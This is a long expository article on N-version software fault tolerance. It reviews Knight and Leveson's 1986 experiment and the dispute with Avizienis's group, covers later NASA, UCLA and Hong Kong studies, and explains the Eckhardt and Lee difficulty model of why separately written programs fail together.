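Brilliant and colleagues thought that programmers made equivalent errors because some parts of the problem were harder than others, and that different errors coincided because some inputs were hard to handle in several parts of the solution. Eckhardt and Lee showed with a mathematical model that variation in difficulty from input to input is enough to make programs fail together, even if the programmers work in complete isolation.

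Explaining shared failures by the difficulty of an input is circular if the only evidence of that difficulty is that many programs fail on it. The 1986 experiment provides a little independent evidence. The students answered a questionnaire about which parts had given them the most trouble, and Knight and Leveson found the answers "surprisingly similar". They did not publish the answers, so readers cannot compare them with the locations of the faults.

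The cosine mistake fits the idea of difficulty less well. Nothing suggests that the four programmers struggled with it. They relied on a fact that is true in mathematics and false in limited-precision arithmetic, and Knight and Leveson put this down to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis. A misconception of this kind gives its owner no reason to slow down or ask a question. Experience was no guarantee against shared faults either: the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had several faults in common with other students. (When coding agents wrote the same program in 2026, many of them shared a mistake about the smallest circle around three points.)

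On the whole, the programmers seem to have worked separately but made mistakes from a common set, and the faults were not simply the work of a few careless students. Bishop calculated that if each of the 45 faults had occurred in a version independently, with the same small probability, about five of the 27 versions would have had no faults. Six had none. Version 26, with seven faults, looks like an exception.

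The difference between a hard part and a misconception matters mainly because it suggests different remedies. Training in numerical analysis would address the cosine mistake. Knight and Leveson saw no clear way to prevent the straight-line mistake, in which programmers failed to list every case. Brilliant and colleagues doubted that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do much to reduce the faults that caused correlated failures.

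### What testing leaves behind

Knight and Leveson suggested that debugging may also have raised the proportion of shared faults before the experiment began, because compilers and tests might catch one-off slips more easily than common misunderstandings. They could not check this directly because they had no record of the faults the students removed while debugging.

Bishop worked out when testing would have this effect. Suppose two versions have 10 faults each and share two of them. If each team removes half of its faults at random, each shared fault has one chance in four of surviving in both versions, so the shared proportion falls on average from 20 percent to 10 percent. If both teams remove faults in the same order, and that order is unrelated to how common each mistake is, the proportion stays at about 20 percent. It rises only if testing tends to remove the rarer mistakes first.

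Random tests like those in the acceptance procedure tend to find the faults that cause the most failures. The proportion could therefore rise only if widely shared mistakes caused fewer failures than others. The four faults that Knight and Leveson described fit this pattern. The shared ones caused at most 231 failures, while the slips caused 607 and 1,297. But Knight and Leveson chose those four as illustrations, and across all the faults, Bishop found little relation between how many versions had a fault and how often it caused failures.

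Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Bishop summarizes one on reactor protection at the German research center KFK, in which problems in the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found. Acceptance testing removed most of the other faults but only two of these, so they made up 10 of the 18 that remained. On the other hand, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 programs with 61 distinct faults, of which seven were similar across programs. Most of the seven were trivial and easy to find with proper testing, although the two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

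Knight and Leveson also cite a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson of eight program versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They thought this made sense because the people who construct test data are likely to overlook the same cases as the people who write the programs.

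## The dispute over the experiment and the later experiments

Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, disputed the 1986 result. In papers and a doctoral thesis, they argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a badly run project, not N-version programming. In a 1990 paper, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one. They complained that none of the criticism had appeared in a refereed journal or anywhere they could respond.

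Avizienis gave his side in a survey published the same year. He regarded N-version programming as a rigorous development process, and he held that the failure counts from any one project reflect how good the process, the specification and the programmers were at the time. For that reason, his group at UCLA played down numerical predictions while it was still refining the process. He thought Knight and Leveson had shown "premature preoccupation with numerical results", as had Scott, Gault and McAllister in *Fault-Tolerant Software Reliability Modeling* (1987), a study meant to validate their reliability models. According to Knight and Leveson, that study got results similar to theirs.

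### A casual process

Avizienis wrote that the 1986 numbers measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He found no isolation rules or communication protocol in the paper, and he thought the specification lacked essential attributes, which he did not name. Joseph added that the programmers had no required standards or methods.

Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition of the method. In 1977, Avizienis and Chen had defined it as the independent generation of two or more functionally equivalent programs from the same specification, and the 27 students had done that. Each student was free to choose a development method, which is different from having none. The UCLA experiments of 1978 and 1983 had followed the same approach. The stricter procedure the critics had in mind came from a UCLA experiment three years after Knight and Leveson's.

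The reply succeeds on the definition, and the programs were not poor by the standards of the time. They failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, whereas Kelly's 18 programs at UCLA had failed on 27 percent of 100 test cases. (Knight and Leveson allowed that those cases may have been chosen for their difficulty.)

The reply doesn't settle whether a stricter process would have changed the result. Avizienis and Lyu conjectured that it would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that testing this would take a controlled experiment in which teams develop the same application under different procedures and the experimenters count the correlated failures. There was no such experiment, so the conjecture was reasonable but had no evidence to support it. Knight and Leveson also found it odd that Avizienis thought it too early to look at numerical results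 but not too early to use the method in commercial aircraft.

Avizienis's weakest objection was to the word "experiment", which he said implies that others could repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson had published the procedure and the specification, and Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents in 2026.

### Testing and isolation

Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few, and he called random inputs "completely unacceptable" for testing critical systems. Knight and Leveson explained that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the million random inputs were meant to simulate the programs in use, not to test them. That answers the complaint about random inputs, since a simulation has to follow the usage distribution. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not have been enough for life-critical software.

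Kelly's version of the objection was that programs contain related faults when nobody has tested them systematically. Knight and Leveson replied that every experiment they knew of had found related faults, however thorough the testing. But they had deliberately kept their own acceptance test short, so the critics had some reason to suspect that a longer one would have changed the failure counts. The NASA experiment described below used a much longer test, and its versions still did not fail independently.

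Avizienis and Lyu wrote that UCLA enforced a communication protocol to isolate its programming teams, and that the 1986 experiment had no such protocol. Knight and Leveson answered that the two protocols were identical and that their paper had described the one they used. "Identical" may be too strong, because the UCLA procedure Avizienis describes also includes formal reviews and a stored record of all messages.

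Their better argument was that programs from the two universities also failed together, which conversations between classmates can't explain.

However, Knight and Leveson overstated this point when they wrote that all correlated failures involved versions from both schools. If k versions fail on an input and both schools are represented, at least k − 1 pairs of the failing versions have one version from each school. If both schools had been represented in all 1,255 coincident failures, there would have been at least 2,501 such pairs, but the published counts give only 1,773.

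### Small programs and student programmers

Avizienis and Lyu also thought the launch interceptor problem was too small to leave much room for diversity. Its specification was 6 pages long and one student's program took only 327 lines, whereas UCLA's automatic landing problem had a 64-page specification and took at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that both problems were small, since software engineers would call a program of 50,000 to 100,000 lines medium-sized. Their programs averaged 554 lines without input and output statements, and UCLA's Pascal program had 491 executable statements.

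This supports their experiment in a comparison with UCLA's, but it doesn't resolve the objection itself. A large program might leave more room for different designs, or it might have more places where programmers misunderstand the same thing. Knight and Leveson had already limited their conclusion to the problem they studied.

The objection about students has a similar weakness. Avizienis contrasted a class project, which each student did alone, with UCLA's teams of two, who worked full time for 12 weeks in the summer and received a research assistant's salary. Knight and Leveson could not see why the pay, the season or two extra weeks should make programmers less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. They passed over a difference that might matter more, which is that two authors can check each other's work. (The NASA teams also had two members, so this alone does not produce independence.)

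All of these experiments used students, and Knight and Leveson accepted that professionals might give different results. They thought the results would not necessarily be better, because students might make more random mistakes and professionals share more training and habits. One participant at Irvine had over ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, but faults in that participant's program caused failures that correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience. This is a single case, and neither their hypothesis about professionals nor the critics' had been tested.

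People still raise this objection. Shape of Code suggested in June 2026 that the 1986 programs failed more often than the programs people wrote for later studies because the 1986 programmers were students. But students also wrote the NASA programs and a 2002 set in Hong Kong, and both sets had higher average failure rates than the 1986 programs.

### Whether a missing answer is a failure

Joseph argued that only similar errors can make an N-version system produce a wrong result, so it was incorrect to count a vote without a majority as a system failure. Knight and Leveson replied that if producing no result were satisfactory, one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time.

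Which side is right depends on whether the system has a safe state or a spare to switch to when the voter cannot choose an output. But the dispute does not affect the test of independence, which counted the failures of individual versions and used no voter.

Kelly had called it extreme to compare all 241 results as one unit, because a version with one wrong result then loses its vote on the other 240. A. J. Margosis, a master's student at Virginia, repeated the voting separately for each result, and Knight and Leveson report that the outcome was identical. With separate voting, two versions that get different results wrong would no longer prevent a correct majority. The failures that did so in the original vote must therefore have been mostly on the same results. Because the results are Boolean, two wrong values for the same result are necessarily equal.

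### Identical faults and coincident failures

Much of the dispute came from comparing two different quantities. Kelly wrote in 1989 that later work had shown the independence assumption "can hold" if programmers follow best practice. His two examples were PODS and the UCLA six-language study. Bishop and his colleagues, however, had found strong dependence between faults in early versions of the PODS programs. The critics repeatedly cited the UCLA study as contradicting the 1986 result.

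UCLA ran this study with the avionics manufacturer Honeywell/Sperry. Six teams each wrote a program to land an airliner automatically, each in a different language (Pascal, C, Ada, Modula-2, Prolog or T). The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including one identical pair. Later testing found five more faults, including another identical pair, and code inspection found six unrelated faults. Avizienis and Lyu concluded that similar errors rarely occurred at the same time, and that their results differed from Knight and Leveson's.

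These are counts of faults, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted failures. One count does not determine the other, as the cosine mistake and the unrelated faults in the 1986 programs show. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that anyone had tested the UCLA programs for independence or published their failure rates.

The UCLA study was also too small to detect the kind of correlation found in 1986. Knight and Leveson report that it simulated use with 1,000 inputs. In the 1986 data, an average pair of versions failed together on 13 inputs in a million. The six UCLA programs made 15 pairs, so if they had been as strongly correlated as those of 1986, the expected number of coincident failures in 1,000 inputs would have been about 0.2, and the group would probably have seen none.

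The fault counts are still informative. Bishop lists two similar faults in the UCLA programs, each in two versions, and traces both to lapses in procedure: illegible text and a team's failure to act on a change to the specification. The researchers then changed the procedure to prevent such lapses. Reducing the number of shared faults should reduce the coincident failures they cause, though nobody can say by how much.

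### How much freedom the UCLA programmers had

Knight and Leveson had a second explanation for the low number of identical faults. Under Avizienis's own rules, a specification should leave out how the program should work, but the UCLA specification contained many design details. It gave exact algorithms for basic operations such as integrators and filters. It also required the programs to compare certain intermediate values, which limited how programmers could combine the steps. The UCLA group itself concluded that part of the logic was overspecified, and noticed that programmers who received an algorithm as a figure generally implemented it from top to bottom.

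The recovery method further restricted the designs. When one version failed, the system replaced its internal values with values taken from the others, so all six had to store the same state. After extra variables in some versions caused a disagreement, the group proposed a rule against such "underground" variables.

Knight and Leveson concluded that the designs were "for all practical purposes, identical", despite the six languages. If so, a low count of identical faults is weaker evidence than it seems. The UCLA group looked for faults by comparing the programs' results, which misses any mistake that all the programs make. An exact algorithm also removes many chances for error, but if the algorithm is wrong, all six programs will be wrong together.

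The evidence for this is hard to dismiss because it comes from the UCLA group's own account. Knight and Leveson also claimed that their own versions were more diverse, though they admitted that diversity had no precise definition and that the claim was their informal opinion. Bishop was less sure that comparison points do much harm, because most of the faults in these experiments were in particular modules and came from gaps in a programmer's knowledge or difficulties with the specification.

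### The NASA experiment

NASA's Langley Research Center had already begun a larger experiment in 1985. Graduate students at North Carolina State, UCLA, Illinois and Virginia formed 20 teams of two and spent ten weeks writing Pascal programs for an inertial measurement unit. This part of a navigation system measures acceleration, here with eight accelerometers on four triangular faces. Each program had to detect failed accelerometers and estimate the acceleration from the working ones.

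Both sides of the dispute took part in a later experiment. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) reported the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, whose seven authors included both Knight and Kelly. According to the paper, sixty programmers developed and certified the versions.

The teams had trouble with the specification. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* reproduces more than 200 of their questions about it, and Bishop gives an average of 150 questions per team. The versions went through 75 acceptance tests and then 1,196 certification tests. The researchers then ran them on about 921,000 inputs to simulate use.

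Knight and Leveson compared the outcome with those of earlier experiments:

| Experiment | Versions | Inputs in simulated use | Average failure rate of one version | Were failures independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | No |
| Kelly, three specifications | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | Not tested |
| UCLA six-language | 6 | 1,000 | Not reported | Not tested |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | No |

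Groups of three NASA versions failed at an average rate of 0.0002, which is lower than the rate for a single version, although estimates of the gain vary widely. The rejection of independence matters more for the dispute because the NASA researchers had used several universities and far more testing than in 1986, and according to Knight and Leveson, their development method was close to that of the UCLA six-language study. Critics could no longer attribute the 1986 result to one casual class project, though they could still blame the specification.

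Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, traced the failures to eight kinds of error in ten of the versions. Their counts total about 95,800 failures, 98 percent of which occurred in only two versions, mostly because each had failed to set a variable properly. The average of 0.006 therefore describes a typical version poorly.

One of the shared errors concerned the detection of bad sensors. A program compares each pair of faces, which makes six comparisons. If one face is bad, the three comparisons that involve it should fail, but noise can make a fourth fail. Five versions, from three universities, handled this case wrongly in different ways. One marked the whole unit as failed. Another counted each failed comparison once for each of its two faces, and its programmers never considered that the total could reach eight. A third checked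 the comparisons in a fixed order and gave a wrong result because of the first failure it found. This type of error made four of the five versions fail together on 133 inputs, and all five on another 47. Such joint failures would almost never happen if the versions failed independently.

Walker and Caglayan also tested pairs of versions for independence. They listed 14 pairs whose dependence they could attribute to the same or similar misconceptions, and 17 whose errors were unrelated but still caused coincident failures. Conversely, two versions both failed to set the status of the acceleration estimate properly after a system failure, but this error never affected both on the same input. These results support Knight and Leveson's argument that counting identical faults cannot replace counting coincident failures.

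The organizers had expected programmers with different backgrounds to make fewer of the same mistakes. Walker and Caglayan concluded that using different sites did not reduce related errors enough to matter. North Carolina State was a partial exception, since its programs had few errors related to errors in programs from other sites.

### Better programs and fewer shared faults

*Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm* (Lyu and He, 1993) reports the most favorable trial of the stricter process. Forty students in 15 teams wrote programs for the automatic landing problem from a revised version of its specification. Bishop reports an average of only 11 questions per team and no specification-related faults after acceptance. His figures for 12 of the versions show two similar faults, each in two versions. Seven of the 12 had no known faults after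 a first acceptance test, and 11 had none after a second.

This supports the critics' view that a good specification and more testing can make shared faults rare. It can't show that the remaining failures are independent, because with only one faulty version, no two versions can fail together. Bishop concluded from this that dependence is a problem only if most of the versions in a system are faulty, so quality control reduces the risk even if it doesn't change the correlation between faulty versions.

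In 2002 Lyu returned to the NASA problem with a corrected specification. Thirty-four teams of four senior undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong each wrote a program in C over 12 weeks. The programs had to pass about 1,200 tests. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, reports that 30 of the 34 never failed on a further 100,000 random inputs.

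Some mistakes from the NASA experiment 17 years earlier recurred in Hong Kong. Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot to limit the sensor input to 12 bits. In both projects, the most common shared faults were in the display module, the easiest part of the program. In Hong Kong, 13 teams set the display mode incorrectly. Cai and colleagues thought programmers tended to neglect this module because it was simple. The acceptance tests caught these faults, so they did not contribute to the later failures.

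Of the four versions that failed, version 22 failed 618 times, version 29 failed 2,760 times, version 34 failed 1,351 times and version 32 failed twice. There were 57 coincident failures, all involving version 34. Cai and colleagues took this low number as evidence for N-version programming, noting that only 4 percent of version 22's failures coincided with a failure of version 34. But version 34 failed on only 1.35 percent of all inputs, so it was about three times as likely to fail when version 22 failed as it was overall.

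They did not test for independence, but their counts are detailed enough to compare the observed coincident failures with the number expected under independence. They divided the inputs into seven classes: six defined by how many sensors had failed earlier and whether another failed during the run, and one for exceptional situations. One can calculate the expected number over all inputs together, or calculate it for each class and add the results.

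| Pair of versions | Failed together | Expected if independent over all inputs | Expected if independent within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 25 | 8.3 | 23.5 |
| 29 and 34 | 32 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| 22 and 29 | 0 | 17.1 | 2.1 |

The versions did not fail independently. Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as expected, and versions 22 and 29 never failed together. These two departures happen to cancel out, so the middle column's total of 63 is close to the 57 observed.

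Versions 22 and 34 failed together more often than independence would predict because the same classes of input were hard for both, as the last column shows. Neither failed in the three classes where no sensor broke during the run, and both failed fairly often in the three where one did. Within each class, their failures look almost independent. Versions 22 and 29 have the reverse pattern, since 29 failed only in exceptional situations, where 22 rarely failed. The classes do not fully explain the joint failures of versions 29 and 34, which failed together more often than expected even within the one class where both failed.

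Cai and colleagues pointed out that version 34 was badly written and contained results typed in by hand for one test case. Without it there would have been no coincident failures. However, they overestimated the benefit of voting. They counted each failing pair in only one group of three, although with 34 versions it belongs to 32 such groups. They also described their versions as 50 times more reliable than NASA's, based on a NASA failure rate of 0.069. The failure counts from Walker and Caglayan imply a rate of about 0.005, which makes the Hong Kong versions about four times as reliable.

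### The objections that nobody has tested

The Hong Kong programs shared fewer failures than NASA's, and Cai and colleagues credited the stable specification, better training and a better-controlled process. Any of these could be the reason, but the two projects also differed in programming language, team size, country and the programmers' experience, and nobody varied one factor while keeping the rest fixed. This series of experiments still lacks the controlled comparison that Knight and Leveson asked for in 1990, so the critics' main conjecture, that a rigorous process makes failures less correlated as well as less frequent, remains open.

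None of these experiments compared professionals with students on the same problem either, and none used programs large enough to settle the objection about small programs. The longest Hong Kong program had 4,512 lines.

Joseph wanted to settle the matter with experience from real systems such as the Airbus A320. Knight and Leveson objected to gathering evidence that way when lives were at stake. The evidence would also be hard to gather. US aviation rules require failures of critical aircraft systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one failure per billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Checking for independence would require observing how often versions fail together at rates this low. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming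 independence at this level, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to accept it as an axiom.

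## The Eckhardt and Lee model: why separate work does not give independent failures

Brilliant and colleagues thought that unrelated mistakes coincided because some inputs were hard to handle in several parts of a program. Eckhardt and Lee had already built a probability model from the idea of hard inputs. They published it as a NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, in January 1985, a year before the journal paper on the 27 versions, and in a journal that December as *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*. They had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs, so they did not fit the model to the 1986 result, but the model predicts a result of that kind. Versions written in complete isolation will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard.

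Avizienis and two colleagues had allowed for dependence by adding a single correlation factor to their calculations. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one number was enough, because the chance that programs fail together probably changes from input to input. They replaced the factor with a function that has a value for every input.

### Drawing an input and drawing a version

The model treats both the next input and the version a team writes as random. The input is drawn from the usage distribution. For the version, Eckhardt and Lee imagine the population of programs that different programmers could have written from the specification, or equivalently the programs produced by a very large number of repetitions of the same project. A team's version is a random draw from this population.

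The *difficulty function* θ(x) is the proportion of the population whose programs fail on input x, and therefore the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on x. Eckhardt and Lee call it the intensity of coincident errors; the name "difficulty" came later. A high value means only that many people's programs fail on the input. The input may be hard to handle, or many programmers may have the same misconception and never notice any difficulty.

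In the Eckhardt and Lee model, two versions are independently developed if they are separate draws, so that knowing which program one team wrote does not help predict which program the other will write. Rules that keep teams from talking to each other are an attempt to achieve this.

Suppose the population consists of the four leap-year programs from the beginning, and a programmer is equally likely to write version A, B, C or D. Two of the four fail on each of the years 1700, 1800 and 1900, so θ is 1/2 for those years. Only B fails on 2000, so θ(2000) = 1/4. For the other 396 years from 1601 to 2000, θ is 0.

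### Why separate versions fail together

Two versions are drawn separately, so the probability that both fail on a given input x is θ(x) × θ(x), which is 1/4 for x = 1900. The two versions therefore fail independently on any single input.

Nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the next step is to average over the usage distribution. Writing E for this average,

- one version fails on a random input with probability E[θ],
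- both versions fail on it with probability E[θ²].

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is defined as Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives the main result:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction from independence. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value for every input that can arise. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes two versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

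In the leap-year population, E[θ] is (3 × 1/2 + 1/4)/400, or about 0.0044, and E[θ²] is (3 × 1/4 + 1/16)/400, or about 0.0020. If failures were independent, the probability that two programs both fail would be E[θ]², or about 0.000019. Two separately written programs would both fail about 100 times as often.

Eckhardt and Lee use coins to show how two events can be correlated even though neither affects the other. Suppose two similar coins each give tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Somebody picks one of the conditions at random, with equal probability, and tosses both coins under it. Each coin gives tails half the time, so if the tosses were independent, the probability of two tails would be 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. It is higher because both coins are subject to the same condition, just as two versions of a program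 receive the same input.

Littlewood and colleagues put the result in terms of evidence. If you see one version fail on an input you know nothing else about, you should conclude that the input is probably a hard one, and so expect the second version to fail too. Dividing the main result by E[θ] gives

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

For leap years this is 46 percent, although a random version fails on a random year less than half a percent of the time.

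Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, pointed out that the same reasoning works with inputs and programs exchanged. The probability that one randomly drawn version fails on two random inputs is higher than the square of the average failure rate, because some versions are worse than others and a version that fails on the first input is more likely to be a bad one.

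### Rare failures are not independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee showed that versions can seldom fail together and still be far from independent. If θ were 0.3 for every input, the versions would be very unreliable and two of them would fail together on 9 percent of inputs, but their failures would be independent. Good programs handle nearly all inputs correctly, so θ is zero or close to it for almost all inputs and higher for a few.

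Bishop's formula for error masking shows how large the effect can be. If θ has the same positive value on a fraction f of inputs and is zero on the rest, two versions fail together 1/f times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This ratio rises if better methods or more testing confine failures to a smaller fraction of inputs, even though the versions can then fail less often, both individually and together.

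### A worked example

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements, so they made up a distribution of difficulty that they thought reasonable. In this distribution, 98.98 percent of inputs never cause a failure, no input makes more than a tenth of the population of programs fail, and the number of inputs halves at each step up in difficulty. The last two columns below follow from the first two.

| Difficulty θ | Inputs per 100,000 | Failures of one version | Failures of two versions together |
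|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98,977 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 512 | 5.12 | 0.051 |
| 0.02 | 256 | 5.12 | 0.102 |
| 0.03 | 128 | 3.84 | 0.115 |
| 0.04 | 64 | 2.56 | 0.102 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 1.60 | 0.080 |
| 0.06 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.058 |
| 0.07 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.039 |
| 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.026 |
| 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20.4 | 0.60 |

A single version fails on about 2 × 10⁻⁴ of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of inputs, the square of that rate. Instead they fail together on about 6 × 10⁻⁶, some 145 times as often, even though at least 90 percent of programmers get any given input right.

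The 27 versions from 1986 allow a comparison with real programs. In *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, Lee and Eckhardt (1987) used the published counts to estimate failure probabilities by averaging over all possible groups of a given size. For pairs, this method gives 13 joint failures per million inputs, about 26 times the 0.5 given by the square of the mean failure rate. The ratio is about 35 if each pair is instead compared with the product of its own two failure rates. The made-up distribution was thus more pessimistic than the launch interceptor results, at least in this respect.

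### Majority voting under the model

Suppose N versions vote, where N is odd. The majority is lost on input x if at least m = (N + 1)/2 versions fail on it. Since the versions are separate draws, the number that fail on x follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of losing the majority is

h(θ) = Σ C(N, k) θᵏ(1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to N,

where θ stands for θ(x) and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k versions out of N. The system's failure probability is the average of this over inputs, E[h(θ)].

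For three versions, h(θ) is 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³, the formula used earlier for three independent versions, with θ in place of p. The independence calculation averages the difficulty of all inputs and then applies the formula once, whereas Eckhardt and Lee apply the formula to each input and then average the results. At low values of θ, doubling the difficulty of an input almost quadruples the chance that a majority of the three versions fails on it, so hard inputs raise the average chance of failure more than easy inputs lower it.

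With the distribution in the table, a majority of three versions fails on about 17 inputs in a million, compared with 204 for a single version. With five versions, the figure falls to 2.3 in a million, roughly a hundredfold improvement over one version. If the versions failed independently, the improvement would be more than two millionfold. A designer who assumed independence would order five versions to get below one failure in a billion inputs, but would need 17 under the model.

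When 17 versions vote, a very small fraction of inputs causes most of the remaining failures. Inputs with a difficulty of 0.08 or more make up 7 in 100,000 inputs and cause only 3 percent of a single version's failures, but they cause about three quarters of the 17-version system's failures.

The average failure rate can therefore be a poor guide to how many versions a system needs. Eckhardt and Lee also considered a population in which only 7 inputs in 100,000 cause any failures, with difficulties of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Its versions fail on an average of 5.5 inputs in a million, which makes them nearly 40 times as reliable as those in the table. Yet a system needs 21 of them, more than it needs of the versions in the table, to get below one failure in a billion. If they failed independently, three would be enough. If only 1 input in 100,000 caused failures, with a difficulty of 0.05, the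 system would need nine.

### When more versions make the system worse

On an input with θ below one half, most of the population is right, and a large enough group of versions will almost certainly contain a correct majority. If θ is above one half, most of the population is wrong, and adding versions makes a wrong majority more certain. At exactly one half, the vote is as good as a coin toss. As N grows, the system's failure probability therefore approaches

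P(θ > 1/2) + ½ P(θ = 1/2).

Adding versions cannot bring the failure probability below this limit unless a smaller group is already below it. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure probability falls as N increases but never drops below 5 × 10⁻⁶.

In another example, the best number of versions is seven, and any more make the system less reliable. A simpler case with the same best number shows why. Suppose that out of every million inputs, 40 have a difficulty of 0.1 and 5 have a difficulty of 0.6, and nobody fails on the others. The expected failures per million inputs are:

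| Versions voting | On inputs with θ = 0.1 | On inputs with θ = 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 3.24 | 4.36 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 3.41 | 3.76 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 3.55 | 3.66 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| 21 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| No limit | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The first few extra versions remove most of the failures on the easier inputs. After seven versions, hardly any of those failures remain, while failures on the five harder inputs continue to increase. The largest systems are still more reliable than a single version. But if only the five harder inputs caused failures, each additional pair of versions would make the system less reliable, and a single version would be the best choice.

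In that last case, voting makes the system less reliable even though a single version fails on only 3 inputs in a million. With independent components, redundancy helps whenever the average failure probability is below one half. In this model, whether voting helps depends on whether θ is below one half on the particular inputs that cause failures.

Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting is on average at least as good as a single version if, at every distance from one half, inputs with θ below one half are at least as likely as inputs with θ above it. The condition works because voting's gain on an input below one half equals its loss on an input the same distance above. With three versions, for example, voting lowers the failure probability from 0.4 to 0.352 on an input with θ = 0.4 and raises it from 0.6 to 0.648 on an input with θ = 0.6. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the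 example in the table violates it and voting still helps there.

No input in the 1986 experiment made more than 8 of the 27 versions fail, so inputs on which most programmers fail seem to have been rare. If an input had a difficulty of one half, the chance that at most 8 of 27 randomly drawn versions would fail on it is under 3 percent. But the experiment's million inputs would probably not have included any from a group of inputs this difficult that arises once in a hundred million, and such a group would be enough to defeat a system meant to fail less than once in a billion.

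### Was independence a fair hypothesis to test?

Eckhardt and Lee's result raises an objection to Knight and Leveson's test, which gave each version a single failure rate for all inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had pointed out that calculations based on independence implicitly assume that all inputs are equally difficult. Rejecting independence might therefore show only that some inputs are harder than others, which programmers already know from handling special cases. The test was also very sensitive, since about 27 more joint failures than expected would have been enough to reject independence.

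The objection is right that rejecting independence does not show that programmers influenced one another, or even that they made similar mistakes. Shape of Code takes an excess of joint failures to imply that similar coding mistakes recur across programs. Similar mistakes are one possible cause, but variation in difficulty produces the same excess even when the mistakes are entirely different.

The test was still useful. An engineer who multiplies two failure rates to predict how often a system will fail is assuming the independence that Knight and Leveson rejected, and some practitioners did this. Independence on each separate input doesn't justify the calculation, because the engineer doesn't know which input will come next. The size of the excess also gives information that the rejection alone does not. An excess of 27 inputs would hardly have mattered to anyone, but Knight and Leveson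 found an excess of more than 1,100.

A weaker baseline, *independence given the input*, is more useful for learning about the programmers. It assumes that two versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and it allows θ to vary freely. This baseline is consistent with many joint failures on hard inputs. Joint failures are evidence of some further connection between the versions only if there are more of them than the difficulty of the inputs explains.

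One can usually estimate θ(x) only from the same failures it is meant to explain. When 8 of 27 versions fail on an input, a difficulty of about 0.3 fits that result because it was calculated from it.

One solution is to group the inputs by something known beforehand, such as the state of the sensors in the Hong Kong data. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, do something similar for programs written by language models. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, their baseline is F₁F₂/T shared failures. They acknowledge that this treats all tests as equally likely to cause failures, so they analyze ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

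Suppose two programs each fail 5 of 100 tests. The baseline is 0.25 shared failures. But if 90 of the tests are so easy that no program fails them, all the failures fall among the other 10, and two unrelated programs would share 2.5 on average. Separating the edge cases removes this underestimate only to the extent that the edge cases are the hard tests and are about equally hard.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, studied the same problem in language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Earlier researchers had found that models agree more than their accuracy would predict. When Jo and colleagues added a difficulty parameter for each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models a strong positive correlation turned slightly negative.

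Their second experiment shows that this correction can hide real correlation. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer seemed correlated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation reappeared when they added models from other companies. These models could answer some of those questions, so the questions were not hard for every model.

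Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any dependence. For example, if an analyst groups the inputs by exactly which versions fail on them, each version either always fails or always succeeds within a group, so no dependence remains, even if one programmer copied another's program. The analyst therefore has to decide, before looking at the failures, how much of the agreement between versions to attribute to difficulty. Jo and colleagues recommend basing this decision on theory and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

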